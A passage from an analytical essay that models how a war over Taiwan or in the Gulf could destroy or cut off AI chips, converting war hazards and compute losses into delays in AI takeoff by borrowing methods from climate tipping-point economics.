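Lost Gulf investment doesn't appear to have held back the leading laboratories either. Epoch AI had said that the loss of Gulf money might show first in the planned share offerings of OpenAI and Anthropic. The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, that Anthropic had offered about $81 billion of shares. Other investors evidently had enough money, at least during a boom.

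### Why a Taiwan war would be different

In 2026 chipmakers could outbid other buyers for gas and helium, and ships from other suppliers could still reach them. Neither advantage would help much in a blockade of Taiwan. The island has to import its gas by sea, and a hostile navy would stop the tankers however much chipmakers offered to pay. Finished chips could not leave either. TSMC's plants in Taiwan do nearly all leading-edge manufacturing and much of the packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working AI chip.

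*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts that in a shooting war over Taiwan, one side or the other would destroy much of the island's chip industry. If China took the island, it would struggle to run what was left, because much of TSMC's advantage lies in the knowledge of its engineers, who might refuse to cooperate.

The plants might survive a blockade and become leverage in negotiations. To end the crisis, the United States might loosen its export controls or let China use TSMC's technology. The world's supply of chips would then recover, but China would get a larger share of it. A takeoff model that tracks only the world's total computing would not show this shift, even though the shift could determine which country leads.

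It is also unclear who would lead after a long interruption. China's own plants would probably suffer less from a war than Taiwan's, but they are not yet competitive, and China, too, depends on Taiwan for much of its computing. The United States would stop selling chips to China and keep TSMC's plant in Arizona and whatever Intel could make. According to the essay, the American lead might therefore survive, but this is very uncertain.

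Production outside Taiwan is growing, but slowly. According to 张, TSMC plans to build 13 advanced manufacturing and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only 5 or 6 abroad, so about 70 percent of the new plants will face the same danger as the old ones. The second Arizona plant should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and the company is looking at sites in Texas. Each new plant abroad makes a war in Taiwan a little less damaging, so the size of the loss depends on when war comes.

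### Twenty months or fifteen years

Estimates of how long it would take to replace Taiwan's chips vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites a report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion in which world microprocessor output falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years.

Much of the gap between the estimates arises because catching up with TSMC means matching its technology, while replacing its output also requires building plants. Building plants takes about two years even in peacetime, so 20 months is close to a best case.

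The long estimate assumes the loss of the whole Taiwanese industry. Samsung and Intel use materials and parts from Taiwan, so their existing plants might stop too. The companies that make chipmaking machines would have to expand at the same time as the chipmakers that need them. New plants might also waste a large share of their wafers for years, because the engineers who know how to get good chips from a difficult process learned it in Taiwan. Rebuilding everything at once would cost trillions of dollars.

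But fifteen years looks too long for AI chips. They are a small part of all microprocessors and the most profitable part, so they would get priority at any plant that still worked, just as they did for helium. A government that considered AI vital to its security would also spend far more than a company could. Even that money could not produce experienced process engineers in a year, so the surviving engineers may matter more than the surviving buildings.

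Even the short estimate implies a severe loss. If no one receives new AI chips for 20 months and existing chips wear out at the 30 percent a year assumed in GATE, the compute stock shrinks by about 39 percent. Had it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would have become 4.6 times as large, so it ends up 87 percent below its expected level. This somewhat overstates the damage, because part of GATE's 30 percent represents chips becoming obsolete, and owners would keep using old chips if they could not buy better ones. With no wear at all, the shortfall would still be 78 percent.

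### Four kinds of loss

The two cases show that a war can reduce computing and research in different ways and at different speeds:

| Kind of loss | When it begins to hurt | Gulf war | Taiwan war | What limits recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware destroyed | At once | Three AWS data centers damaged | Mainly if the war spreads to data centers | Repairs and the supply of new chips |
| New chips stopped | After shipments already on their way arrive | No sign of it | Most advanced chips | Plants, machines and engineers |
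| Money withdrawn | After a year or more | Gulf funds at risk | Likely in a world recession | Other investors |
| Researchers lost or dispersed | At once for AI research, later for chips | No sign of it | TSMC's engineers | Years of training |

Destroying hardware causes the sharpest drop in compute, but also the one that people can repair most quickly if the chip plants still work. Interrupting the supply of new chips has little effect at first, because existing data centers keep running, but the shortfall grows every month. If both happened together, there would be no new chips to replace the destroyed ones.

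Withdrawn investment takes the longest to reduce the compute stock, because companies usually finish projects they have started. The first phase of Stargate UAE, for example, is continuing with some added protection, while the plans for later phases have changed. A modeller would therefore leave compute growth unchanged for a year or two after investors lose confidence, then reduce it.

Losing people affects two parts of a model. METR's equation includes human AI researchers, and losing half of them halves the rate of software progress at any stage short of full automation, because people still have to do whatever AI cannot. The equation doesn't include chip engineers, so a modeller would have to represent their loss as a longer recovery after a war. Researchers who move to another country are a smaller loss to the world than to their old employer, since they take their knowledge with them.

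### The odds of a war over Taiwan

China's preparations are a reason to take the danger of a Taiwan war seriously. China is building barges for landing troops, practicing amphibious landings with civilian ferries, and holding exercises around Taiwan that could turn into a blockade at short notice. Its military reportedly wants to be ready for a conflict by 2027, the military's hundredth anniversary. China's leaders may also fear that slower growth and an aging population will weaken the country later, and Xi Jinping may want to take Taiwan in his lifetime.

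*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites odds from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, of 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent for one before 2030. The essay calls the 22 percent figure perhaps a little high. It gives Xi's age as 72, so the odds date from between June 2025 and June 2026. Months have since passed without an invasion, which by itself should lower both figures.

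But the odds of an invasion are too narrow a measure of the risk to the chip supply. The markets did not seem to count a blockade, which could stop exports without a landing, and other markets gave higher odds for more limited conflicts. Before turning such odds into a yearly hazard, a forecaster should decide which events would cut off the chip supply.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether Taiwan could deter an attack. One pointed out that Taiwan had a secret nuclear program until the late 1980s and now has cruise missiles that can reach important targets on the mainland. Another replied that trying to build nuclear weapons would make war very likely, and that China's air defenses could stop most of the missiles. Neither claimed to give an expert estimate, but the exchange shows why the hazard could rise or fall when Taiwan arms itself.

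### Would progress in AI make an attack more likely?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that if one country came close to building an AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that the country might use the AI to dominate them or lose control of it. They could respond by sabotaging the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centers. The paper calls this situation "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

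They think the threat of attack is stabilizing, because a government that expects sabotage has less reason to race ahead, so the attack may never come. A takeoff model that followed their argument would raise the hazard of an attack as the leading project pulls ahead, and would also account for the chance that the project might slow down to avoid one. A forecaster who included only the hazard would predict too many attacks, and one who included neither effect would predict too fast a takeoff.

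Critics doubt that rivals could act in time. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a government may be unable to tell how close a foreign laboratory is to a breakthrough, so it might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Data centers are easy to find, but the progress of the software inside them is hard to observe. Sabotage might also bring only a short delay if the laboratory had copies of its software and computing elsewhere, and bombing a nuclear power's data centers could start a much larger war. These are strong objections to relying on the threat of attack to keep the peace, but weaker reasons to expect no attacks, because a frightened government that misjudges its rival may attack anyway.

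The essay on Taiwan argues instead that war may come first, for reasons unrelated to AI. It criticizes AI forecasts for mostly assuming that a conflict with China would be about AI. In AI 2027, China considers an invasion or blockade only in response to the American advantage in computing, and in another scenario it does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, after American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The essay points to a military anniversary, a shrinking workforce and an aging leader. These pressures depend on the passage of time, so on this view the hazard of war does not depend on AI capability.

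This argument is stronger the later takeoff comes. The essay noted that some forecasters behind AI 2027 expected superintelligence only in the 2030s, which would leave many years in which an unrelated war could break out. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts earlier, which shortens that period. The essay also asked forecasters to say when they ignore such shocks and to estimate how likely the shocks are. The AI Futures Project has since said that its forecasts assume no such shocks, but it has not published an estimate.

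Iran's attacks fit the calendar view better than the sabotage view. Iran struck American-linked data centers in retaliation for airstrikes, not to stop a dangerous AI project, and the sites it damaged did not run AI. Growth in AI seems to have affected what was targeted more than when the war began. A model could represent this with a hazard rate that does not depend on AI capability and a loss that grows with the amount of computing within missile range.

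The Taiwan case may combine both effects. A war that began over sovereignty could make American and Chinese leaders pay closer attention to AI, and according to the essay, they would then attack chip plants and data centers and perhaps assassinate people. The hazard of further attacks would jump after the first one, as the hazard of the Atlantic circulation tipping does in DSICE once Greenland has tipped. AI could also make the first attack less likely for a time. As long as China needs Taiwanese chips for its own AI projects, a war would reduce its computing power while it is trying to catch up, but that restraint weakens as Chinese plants improve.

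## A worked example: adding a hazard to a small takeoff model

A model small enough to check on a calculator can combine the odds of a war over Taiwan with the number of chips that would be lost in one. Let x be progress through the takeoff, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. In the basic version, x rises steadily over T years, so x = t/T after t years. At most one interruption can happen. The calculations compare a fast takeoff of 2 years with a slow one of 10.

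The war odds and the growth of computing come from published sources. The other inputs are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own values.

### From betting odds to a yearly hazard

The play-money odds that *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites were 22 percent for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37 percent for one before 2030. The chance of no invasion therefore falls from 0.78 to 0.63 during 2028 and 2029. The DSICE modellers used the survival formula to turn experts' cumulative probabilities into a hazard, and the same step works here:

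h = ln(0.78 / 0.63) / 2 = 0.107

This is a hazard of 10.7 percent a year. Dividing the 15-point difference by two gives 7.5 percent, which is too low because only 78 percent of histories reach 2028 without a war.

The figures for the two dates determine the total hazard between them, whatever the hazard was before 2028. But the result comes from the difference between two rough numbers, so small errors matter. If the second figure were 32 percent instead of 37, the hazard for 2028 and 2029 would be 6.9 percent a year. If only the first figure changed, from 22 to 17 percent, the hazard would be 13.8 percent a year, since more of the expected wars would have to fall in those two years.

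Like the expert survey behind DSICE, the odds don't show whether the hazard accrues with time or with progress in AI.

The calculations below use a hazard of 5 percent a year, about half the inferred figure, to allow for the months that have passed without an invasion. Counting blockades would raise the hazard.

### Three hazards and two speeds

The first hazard is a constant 5 percent a year. The second is state-dependent, at 2 percent a year plus 10 percent times x, so it rises from 2 to 12 percent as AI advances. It averages 7 percent a year over the takeoff, and multiplying that average by T gives the cumulative hazard.

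The third follows Lemoine and Traeger's unknown-threshold model. A rival attacks as soon as progress passes a trigger level that only the rival knows, and the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 4. The takeoff ends at 1, so the chance that the trigger falls within it is one in four.

| Hazard | Cumulative hazard, T = 2 | Chance of interruption, T = 2 | Cumulative hazard, T = 10 | Chance of interruption, T = 10 |
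|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5% a year | 0.10 | 9.5% | 0.50 | 39% |
| 2% a year + 10% × x | 0.14 | 13% | 0.70 | 50% |
| Unknown trigger between 0 and 4 | 0.29 | 25% | 0.29 | 25% |

A fast takeoff avoids most of the risk in the first two rows because it leaves less time for a war to start, but it avoids none of the risk from the trigger in the third row. The trigger's yearly hazard starts at 12.5 percent in the fast takeoff and 2.5 percent in the slow one, but the slow takeoff lasts five times as long, so the total risk is the same. Whether the fast takeoff is safer therefore depends on the kind of hazard. The trigger is the largest danger in a two-year takeoff and the smallest in a ten-year one.

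A pause distinguishes the hazards in the same way. Suppose a government pauses a two-year takeoff for two years at its halfway point, x = 0.5. The constant hazard adds 0.10 to the cumulative hazard during the pause, which raises the chance of interruption from 9.5 to 18 percent. The state-dependent hazard stays at 7 percent a year and adds 0.14, which raises the chance from 13 to 24 percent. The trigger depends on progress, which has stopped, so the chance stays at 25 percent.

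If the model has both a constant hazard and a trigger, the survival probabilities multiply. For the fast takeoff, 0.905 times 0.75 gives 0.68, so the chance of interruption is 32 percent. For the slow takeoff, the chance is 55 percent.

The assumption that x rises steadily affects the results for the state-dependent hazard, but not for the constant hazard or the trigger. Takeoff models usually have progress start slowly and then speed up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) uses a scenario in which takeoff lasts 18 months, and the equations put capability at only about 0.18 after the first nine. A simple curve with a similar shape is x = (t/T)², whose average is one third instead of one half. With this curve, the average hazard falls from 7 to 5.3 percent a year, and the chance of interruption in the slow takeoff falls from 50 to 41 percent.

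### Hazard per year and hazard per step

The distinction between state and step risks is older than these models. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence. An asteroid strike is a state risk because the total risk grows the longer people live on an unprotected planet. Creating the first superintelligence is a step risk because the risk comes from a single event, however long people wait for it. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use the idea of state risk to argue that faster technical progress can lower the total risk of catastrophe, because the world spends less time at each dangerous level of technology.

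The hidden trigger is a step hazard, so the total risk from it doesn't depend on speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) makes the same point about the risk of losing control of AI, and adds that slower research increases only the state risk.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) combines the two kinds of hazard. Its full-speed takeoff has the same cumulative hazard as Gan's, 1.39, and half of that comes from each kind. If the takeoff took twice as long and nothing else changed, the state half would double and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to 87.5 percent. The chance would fall to 65 percent if the takeoff took half as long, and would still be 50 percent if it were instantaneous.

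In that model, safety researchers keep working, and a year of their work at the normal rate cuts the hazard at every later level to 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower takeoff can therefore be much safer. The nearest equivalent for chips is building plants outside Taiwan. A slower takeoff gives companies more time to build them, but these plants mainly reduce the loss from a war and do little to prevent one.

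Speed could also be dangerous in itself. If rivals panic when they see AI improving quickly, the hazard might rise with the square of the speed. If speed is 1/T and the hazard is 0.5/T², the cumulative hazard over the takeoff is 0.5/T. The chance of an attack is then 22 percent in the two-year takeoff and 5 percent in the ten-year one. Nobody has measured how rivals would react, so this case shows only that a fast takeoff isn't necessarily safer than a slow one.

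### How fast computing grows

To convert lost chips into lost time, a modeller needs to know how quickly the compute stock doubles. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated on 5 November, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Some signs point to a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

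The stock of chips is all past sales minus the chips that owners have retired. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the stock grows at that rate too. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, a doubling time of 7.6 months. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the past year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold, or a doubling every 8.7 months. A doubling time of nine months is therefore a reasonable round figure, though slightly slow.

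These estimates do not account for chip retirements, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, but this makes little difference while the stock is growing fast. If it grows 2.5-fold a year, 84 percent of all chips are less than two years old.

### From lost chips to lost months

Suppose a war destroys a share ω of the compute stock, and the remainder then grows at the old percentage rate. With a doubling time of D months, the stock falls behind its old path by

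delay = D · log₂[1 / (1 − ω)]

With D at nine months, this gives:

| Share of the compute stock lost | Delay in computing | Delay with a 20-month halt in production |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 months | 21 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 29 months |
| 90% | 30 months | 50 months |

If chips don't wear out, each month without new ones adds a month to the delay. The last column assumes this and shows a halt as long as the shortest published estimate of the time other firms would need to catch up with TSMC. With wear of 30 percent a year, as in GATE, a 20-month halt would add about 26 months instead of 20.

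Lost output takes much longer to make up than lost compute. In the main case of the 2015 version of DSICE, a tipping event eventually reduces world output by 10 percent. An economy that grows at 2 percent a year needs ln(1/0.9)/ln(1.02) = 5.3 years to recover from that loss, about 46 times as long as the compute stock needs to recover from the same percentage loss. The two delays are similar as shares of the period each model covers. Six weeks is about 6 percent of a two-year takeoff, and 5.3 years is about 5 percent of a century.

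The delay formula assumes that the war hits chip production as hard as it hits the existing stock. If bombs fall only on data centers and the chip plants stay on schedule, the shortfall is a fixed number of chips, which matters less as the stock grows. After a loss of half the stock, computing is at first nine months behind where it would have been without the war, then 3.7 months behind after nine months and 1.7 months behind after eighteen. However, the new chips would need data centers to house them, and according to Epoch AI, a very large data center takes about two years to build.

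World totals can also be a poor guide to how much computing power a single laboratory has. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the five AI developers with the most computing power together used less than half of the world's working AI chips, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. If half of all chips disappeared, a laboratory that had used 12 percent of the original stock could maintain its computing power by renting 24 percent of the remaining chips. Rich laboratories could probably outbid most other users, as chipmakers did for helium during the Gulf war.

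By the time of a later takeoff, a laboratory that loses half of its chips may no longer be able to replace them by outbidding others, because the leading laboratories may already use most of the world's computing power. OpenAI's computing power has recently grown about fourfold a year, faster than the world total. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than everyone else, and within five years they use about 80 percent.

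### From lost computing to a later milestone

A nine-month delay in computing delays the end of the takeoff by less than nine months, because research continues on the remaining chips. If the takeoff is nearly over, there is also little left to slow down.

Gan's equation for capability research makes it possible to calculate the difference. The speed of progress is the product of two terms. One depends only on how capable AI already is, which allows for AI speeding up its own research. The other is the square root of the computing devoted to research, so four times the computing doubles the speed. It follows that a takeoff needs a fixed total from the second term to get from any given level to the end, however long that takes. If computing doubles every nine months, its square root doubles every 18. A milestone that was n months away before the loss is then n′ months away after it:

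n′ = 18 · log₂[1 + (2^(n/18) − 1) / √(1 − ω)]

For example, suppose half the chips disappear a year before the end. The term 2^(12/18) is 1.587. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 0.707 gives 0.831. The logarithm of 1.831 to base 2 is 0.872, and 18 times that is 15.7 months. The milestone arrives 3.7 months late. Other cases work out as follows, if growth resumes immediately:

| Time left before the loss | Delay if 10% is lost | Delay if 50% is lost | Delay if 90% is lost |
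|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 months | 2.1 months | 9.6 months |
| 12 months | 0.5 months | 3.7 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 0.8 months | 5.8 months | 22 months |
| 60 months | 1.2 months | 8.2 months | 28 months |

For distant milestones, the delay approaches the figures in the previous table. A halt in production shows the same pattern more strongly. If existing chips keep running but no new ones arrive for 20 months, a milestone one year away slips by 3.3 months, one two years away by 10.5 months, and one five years away by almost 18 months.

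The square root is an assumption in Gan's scenario. The delays to near milestones would be longer if research depended more heavily on computing, and shorter if AI labor could easily replace experiments.

A laboratory that loses chips is also worse off than one that pauses by choice. In Gan's scenario, computing keeps doubling every six months while research is paused. After a year-long pause, the laboratory has four times as many chips and can repeat its planned research schedule with an eighth of its computing instead of half. A blockade stops the growth in computing as well as the research, so the laboratory builds up no such reserve.

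### A chip supply that dries up gradually

So far, growth in the model's compute stock has halted immediately. In practice, a blockade would take time to affect data centers, because some chips would already be at sea or waiting for installation, and plants outside Taiwan would have materials in stock. A transition time like the one in DSICE can represent this delay, with the monthly growth rate of the compute stock falling linearly from its normal level to zero over τ months.

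The growth rate that goes missing after s months is then a share s/τ of the normal rate. Adding up the missing growth gives the delay in computing:

delay = s² / (2τ) while s is below τ

delay = s − τ/2 afterward

| Months since the blockade began | Immediate halt | Transition of 12 months | Transition of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |
| 12 | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
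| 24 | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| 36 | 36 months | 30 months | 24 months |

In the long run, a transition of τ months has the same effect as an immediate halt that starts τ/2 months later. The transition makes much more difference in the first months. For example, if a blockade begins one year before the end of a takeoff, an immediate halt delays the milestone by 3.3 months, while a halt with a 12-month transition delays it by about one month.

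Installation times indicate how large the buffer is. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. Epoch AI estimates that 16 million of these were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two. Working computing power would therefore keep growing for three to six months after the last delivery. But the buffer may be shrinking. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and had reduced this to weeks by the end of the year.

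A long transition makes a tipping event less important in DSICE because the planner discounts later losses. It has a similar effect in a takeoff forecast, even without a discount rate, because any shortage that arrives after x has reached 1 comes too late to affect the date. If chip supply took five years to fall to zero, computing would be only 1.2 months behind after the first year, and a two-year takeoff would hardly be affected.

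### Which input matters most

The average delay in computing is the chance of an interruption multiplied by the delay it causes. The base case in the next table is a ten-year takeoff with a constant hazard of war of 5 percent a year, in which a war destroys half the compute stock and halts production for 20 months. Each of the other rows changes one input.

| Case | Chance of interruption | Delay in computing if it happens | Average delay |
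|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 39% | 29 months | 11 months |
| Hazard of 2% a year | 18% | 29 months | 5 months |
| Hazard of 10.7% a year | 66% | 29 months | 19 months |
| Takeoff of 2 years | 9.5% | 29 months | 3 months |
| 10% of the stock lost | 39% | 21 months | 8 months |
| 90% of the stock lost | 39% | 50 months | 20 months |
| No halt in production | 39% | 9 months | 4 months |
| Halt of 5 years | 39% | 69 months | 27 months |
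| Computing doubles every 7.6 months | 39% | 28 months | 11 months |

The average delay depends most on the length of the halt. With the longest published estimate, about 15 years, the average delay would exceed six years. The doubling time, for which the data are best, hardly changes the result. A forecaster with limited time would learn more by asking engineers how fast other companies could expand production than by refining the estimate of the compute stock's growth rate.

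The choice between a yearly hazard and a hidden trigger matters more for a two-year takeoff than for a ten-year one. Over two years, switching from a yearly hazard to a hidden trigger raises the chance of interruption from 9.5 to 25 percent. We can't tell from betting odds or past wars which is right.

In the base case, the average delay is about 11 months, but no history has a delay of that length: 61 percent have no interruption and the other 39 percent have a delay of 29 months. The figures also measure the delay in computing, which overstates the delay to the milestone when war comes late. If the base-case war came one year before the end, the milestone would slip by about 9.5 months.

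The model omits several things that would change these numbers. It allows only one interruption, and it leaves out the withdrawal of investment and the loss of engineers. Its companies also do not stockpile chips or move production before the war, though doing either would reduce the loss. Because the model treats the world as one project, it cannot show one country overtaking another.

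## Where climate tipping and the loss of compute differ

The worked example took its formulas from models of ice sheets and ocean currents. Not all of the obvious objections to using them for a war over chips are good.

### "Climate damage is slow, and compute loss is abrupt"

A missile can wreck a data center in seconds, while the Greenland ice sheet takes 1,500 years to melt in DSICE. But a tipping event can be triggered in a single year, and a blockade does its damage over months because existing chips keep running.

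Relative to the period a model covers, a chip supply that dries up over 12 months changes more slowly than a climate system that tips over 50 years. The chip shortage takes up half of a two-year takeoff, while the climate transition takes up a quarter of the two centuries for which the climate experts gave their probabilities.

A bigger difference is how soon people learn that the event has begun. *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points* (2024) points out that scientists can usually locate the exact threshold only after the climate has crossed it, and that the tipping may then take years to centuries. A planner might go on emitting for decades without knowing that tipping had begun. A blockade of Taiwan would be in the news the same day. A takeoff modeller can therefore assume that companies and governments respond at once, except perhaps to covert sabotage.

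AI companies can also back up part of what they own, which no one can do with an ice sheet. A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single disk. A company that keeps a copy elsewhere does not lose the model when a strike destroys a data center.

### "Climate tipping is permanent, but people can rebuild factories"

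In van der Ploeg and de Zeeuw's model, people rebuild lost capital because the best long-run level of capital hasn't changed. Some theories of where industries settle give a reason to doubt this. Companies gather near suppliers and skilled workers, and each arrival makes the place more attractive to the next. A large temporary shock could permanently break up such a cluster, and chipmaking in Taiwan looks like a good candidate. That would be a tipping point with hysteresis.

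Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, tested this possibility using the Allied bombing of Japan. The bombing destroyed almost half of all buildings in 66 cities and killed 300,000 people. About 80 percent of the cities in the study were almost untouched, so Davis and Weinstein could compare them with the bombed cities.

Davis and Weinstein asked whether the cities that lost most ground during the war grew fastest afterward. A city's growth between 1940 and 1947 reflects more than bombs, so they used only the part of it that deaths and destroyed buildings per resident could predict. They then estimated the coefficient b in

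growth 1947–1960 = constant + b × (growth 1940–1947) + other factors

A b of 0 means the loss was permanent, and a b of −1 means the city regained everything it had lost relative to other cities. Across 303 cities, the estimate was −1.05, with a standard error of 0.10.

American bombers might have hit fast-growing cities harder, which would exaggerate the recovery. When Davis and Weinstein allowed for growth before the war, their estimate was −0.76 for 1960 but reached −1.03 by 1965. Government money for reconstruction explains little of the recovery. In the four most heavily damaged cities, it accounted for less than one percentage point of the 55 to 96 percent growth between 1947 and 1960.

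Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their prewar growth trends, although the atomic bombs immediately killed about 21 and 8.5 percent of their populations, respectively. Hiroshima took a little longer than other cities. Returning refugees alone cannot explain these two recoveries, though they might explain the recovery in most other cities, where few residents had died.

A city's population could recover without its old industries coming back, so *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 cities. It found no sign that the bombing had pushed cities into a new, lasting pattern. A typical city regained both its share of the country's manufacturing and the particular industries it had before.

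This is good evidence against treating the bombing of factories as a tipping event, but it has limits. The studies measure each city's share of the national total, and a city can regain its share while the country as a whole is still poorer. The bombing also ended for good in 1945, whereas investors in Taiwan might expect another attack or find the island under foreign rule. No Japanese city made nearly all of the world's supply of anything as important as advanced chips.

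The recovery was also slow by the standards of a takeoff. With b at −0.76, about a quarter of the relative loss remained after 13 years. If the gap closed by the same proportion each year, four fifths of the loss remained after two years and half after a little over six.

### "Losing researchers is worse than losing equipment"

Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, compared the loss of scientists with the loss of buildings at German universities. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents, and Allied bombs later destroyed university buildings. Both losses varied widely across departments. Because the causes lay outside science, Waldinger could treat the losses as accidents from a department's point of view and compare their effects on its research.

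Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output typically varies), and the reduction persisted in the long run. Losing 10 percent of its buildings and equipment reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect faded. Losing star scientists did the most harm.

These results apply well to the engineers who know how to run an advanced chip plant. They apply less well to AI research, because AI researchers need enormous amounts of computing, whereas a physicist in the 1930s could do a lot with modest equipment. In Gan's scenario, halving a laboratory's computing slows its research by 29 percent, even if nobody leaves.

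As AI takes over the research, losing equipment also means losing researchers. In Ord's equation, destroying a tenth of the chips removes a tenth of the artificial researchers. They are easy to replace once new chips arrive, because someone only has to load the saved weights, whereas a university that dismisses a great physicist has no saved copy to restore. Late in a takeoff, losing human AI researchers may therefore matter less than Waldinger's results suggest, but losing chip engineers still matters because companies need them to replace the chips.

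Waldinger's figures also describe departments, not science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad.

### What could make an AI disruption permanent

A lasting ban on training large models would be a regime shift, because it would change the rules under which AI develops while leaving the chips and the engineers in place. It would not be an absorbing state, because a later government could repeal it or break it. A modeller could give the ban its own yearly chance of ending. If that chance is 5 percent, an invented figure, the ban lasts 20 years on average and has a 77 percent chance of surviving the first five. Most takeoff forecasts would change little if they treated the ban as permanent.

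A war that doesn't end could have a similar effect. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes a scenario in which China disables American chip plants with cyberattacks and the United States retaliates against Chinese plants, until perhaps nobody is making chips. The country that started with more chips would then have the advantage. Nobody could rebuild much while the attacks continued, so the kind of recovery that Davis and Weinstein found would not begin.

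A loss of compute might have permanent effects even if the compute stock later recovered in full. A comment on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong, points out that China could bring American computing down to about its own level by cutting off the supply of chips from Taiwan. Neither country's leading AI company would then have a lead to give up if its AI turned out to be misaligned. By the time the lost chips were replaced, the world could already have gone through the most dangerous part of the takeoff with two evenly matched rivals.

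### "Nature does not react to forecasts, but governments do"

People respond to climate forecasts by cutting emissions, which lowers the chance of tipping through temperature, a variable already in the model. The forecasts don't change the hazard at a given temperature, such as 2 °C. A forecast of war, however, can change the hazard even if AI capability and every other variable the modeller tracks stay the same.

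The size of the loss can change too. *The Risk of a Taiwan Invasion Is Rising Fast* (2025), a report by Recorded Future, which sells threat analysis, describes an invasion as unlikely for now. It predicts that by 2027 China's leaders will probably be able to consider one while limiting the harm to China, and it recommends that businesses diversify. If chipmakers follow this advice, a war will do less damage. But a war may also become more likely, because countries that need Taiwan less have less reason to defend it. Suppose moving plants abroad cuts the delay a war would cause from 30 months to 20 but raises the hazard of war from 5 to 7.5 percent a year. The expected delay stays at 1.5 months per year of exposure.

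Publishing a forecast can make it wrong. Suppose the hazard would be 10 percent a year without any forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads to precautions that lower the hazard by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 10 percent would then lower the hazard to 5 percent. Only a forecast of about 6.7 percent would be correct, because the precautions would lower the hazard by about 3.3 points, to 6.7 percent.

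Alarm at a published forecast can also raise the hazard, because rivals may arm themselves or prepare to strike first. If the hazard starts at 2 percent and each published percentage point adds half a point, only a forecast of 4 percent matches the hazard it produces. If each published point added a full point or more, every forecast would be too low. Nobody has measured these reactions, so forecasters can't correct for them with any confidence, but it would help to state whether a forecast hazard assumes that governments act on it.

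Horvitz (2026), in *Can prediction markets create the future they predict?*, raises a similar question about betting markets, where people can bet on events such as wars. A bettor with influence over such an event could have a financial reason to bring it about. This risk seems minor for an invasion of Taiwan, because the stakes for governments are far larger than any bet.

Governments also react after a disruption has begun. During the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Taiwan's government announced that a "major" gas exporter had promised to meet Taiwan's needs. Epoch AI thought the United States might make sure Taiwan got enough gas if a shortage threatened chip production. An estimate of lost chips that leaves out such help will be too high if the help can get through.

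### "Climate models choose a policy, while takeoff forecasts predict"

This difference makes some of the best-known results of climate economics unusable in a forecast. The social cost of carbon, the optimal carbon tax, the precautionary return on capital and the premium for avoiding risk all depend on a planner who compares welfare before and after the event. Among the larger takeoff models, only GATE has such a planner, and Epoch AI uses it mainly to work out how investment might develop.

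A forecaster also needs to know less than a planner. Forecasting a date requires only the hazard along AI's likely path. A planner must also know how the hazard would change on a different path, which betting odds don't show. A constant hazard of 5 percent a year may therefore be good enough for a forecast but useless for deciding whether to slow AI down.

A model for policymakers would have to specify whose welfare counts. The planner in DICE acts for the whole world, so it would not start a war. A useful model would need at least two governments, each choosing its policy in response to the other. It would also have to specify whether a delay in AI is good or bad, though a forecast of when a milestone will be reached would not. Slower progress postpones the benefits of AI but leaves more time for safety research, and people disagree about which matters more.

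Once a government had made these choices, some of the missing results would have rough equivalents. A charge on each step in AI capability could replace the carbon tax, and it would equal the added risk of war multiplied by the loss a war would cause. If the risk of war depended only on the date, the charge would be zero or negative, because a faster takeoff would then be safer.

The precautionary return would become the extra amount worth paying for chips or plants that an attack could not reach. Suppose a plant abroad costs $5 billion a year more than the same plant in Taiwan and would save $150 billion if war came. The plant abroad is worth building if the hazard of war is above 5/150, or 3.3 percent a year. A risk-averse government would build it at a somewhat lower hazard. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the same as for a sea wall.

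### "Climate hazards have a firmer basis than war hazards"

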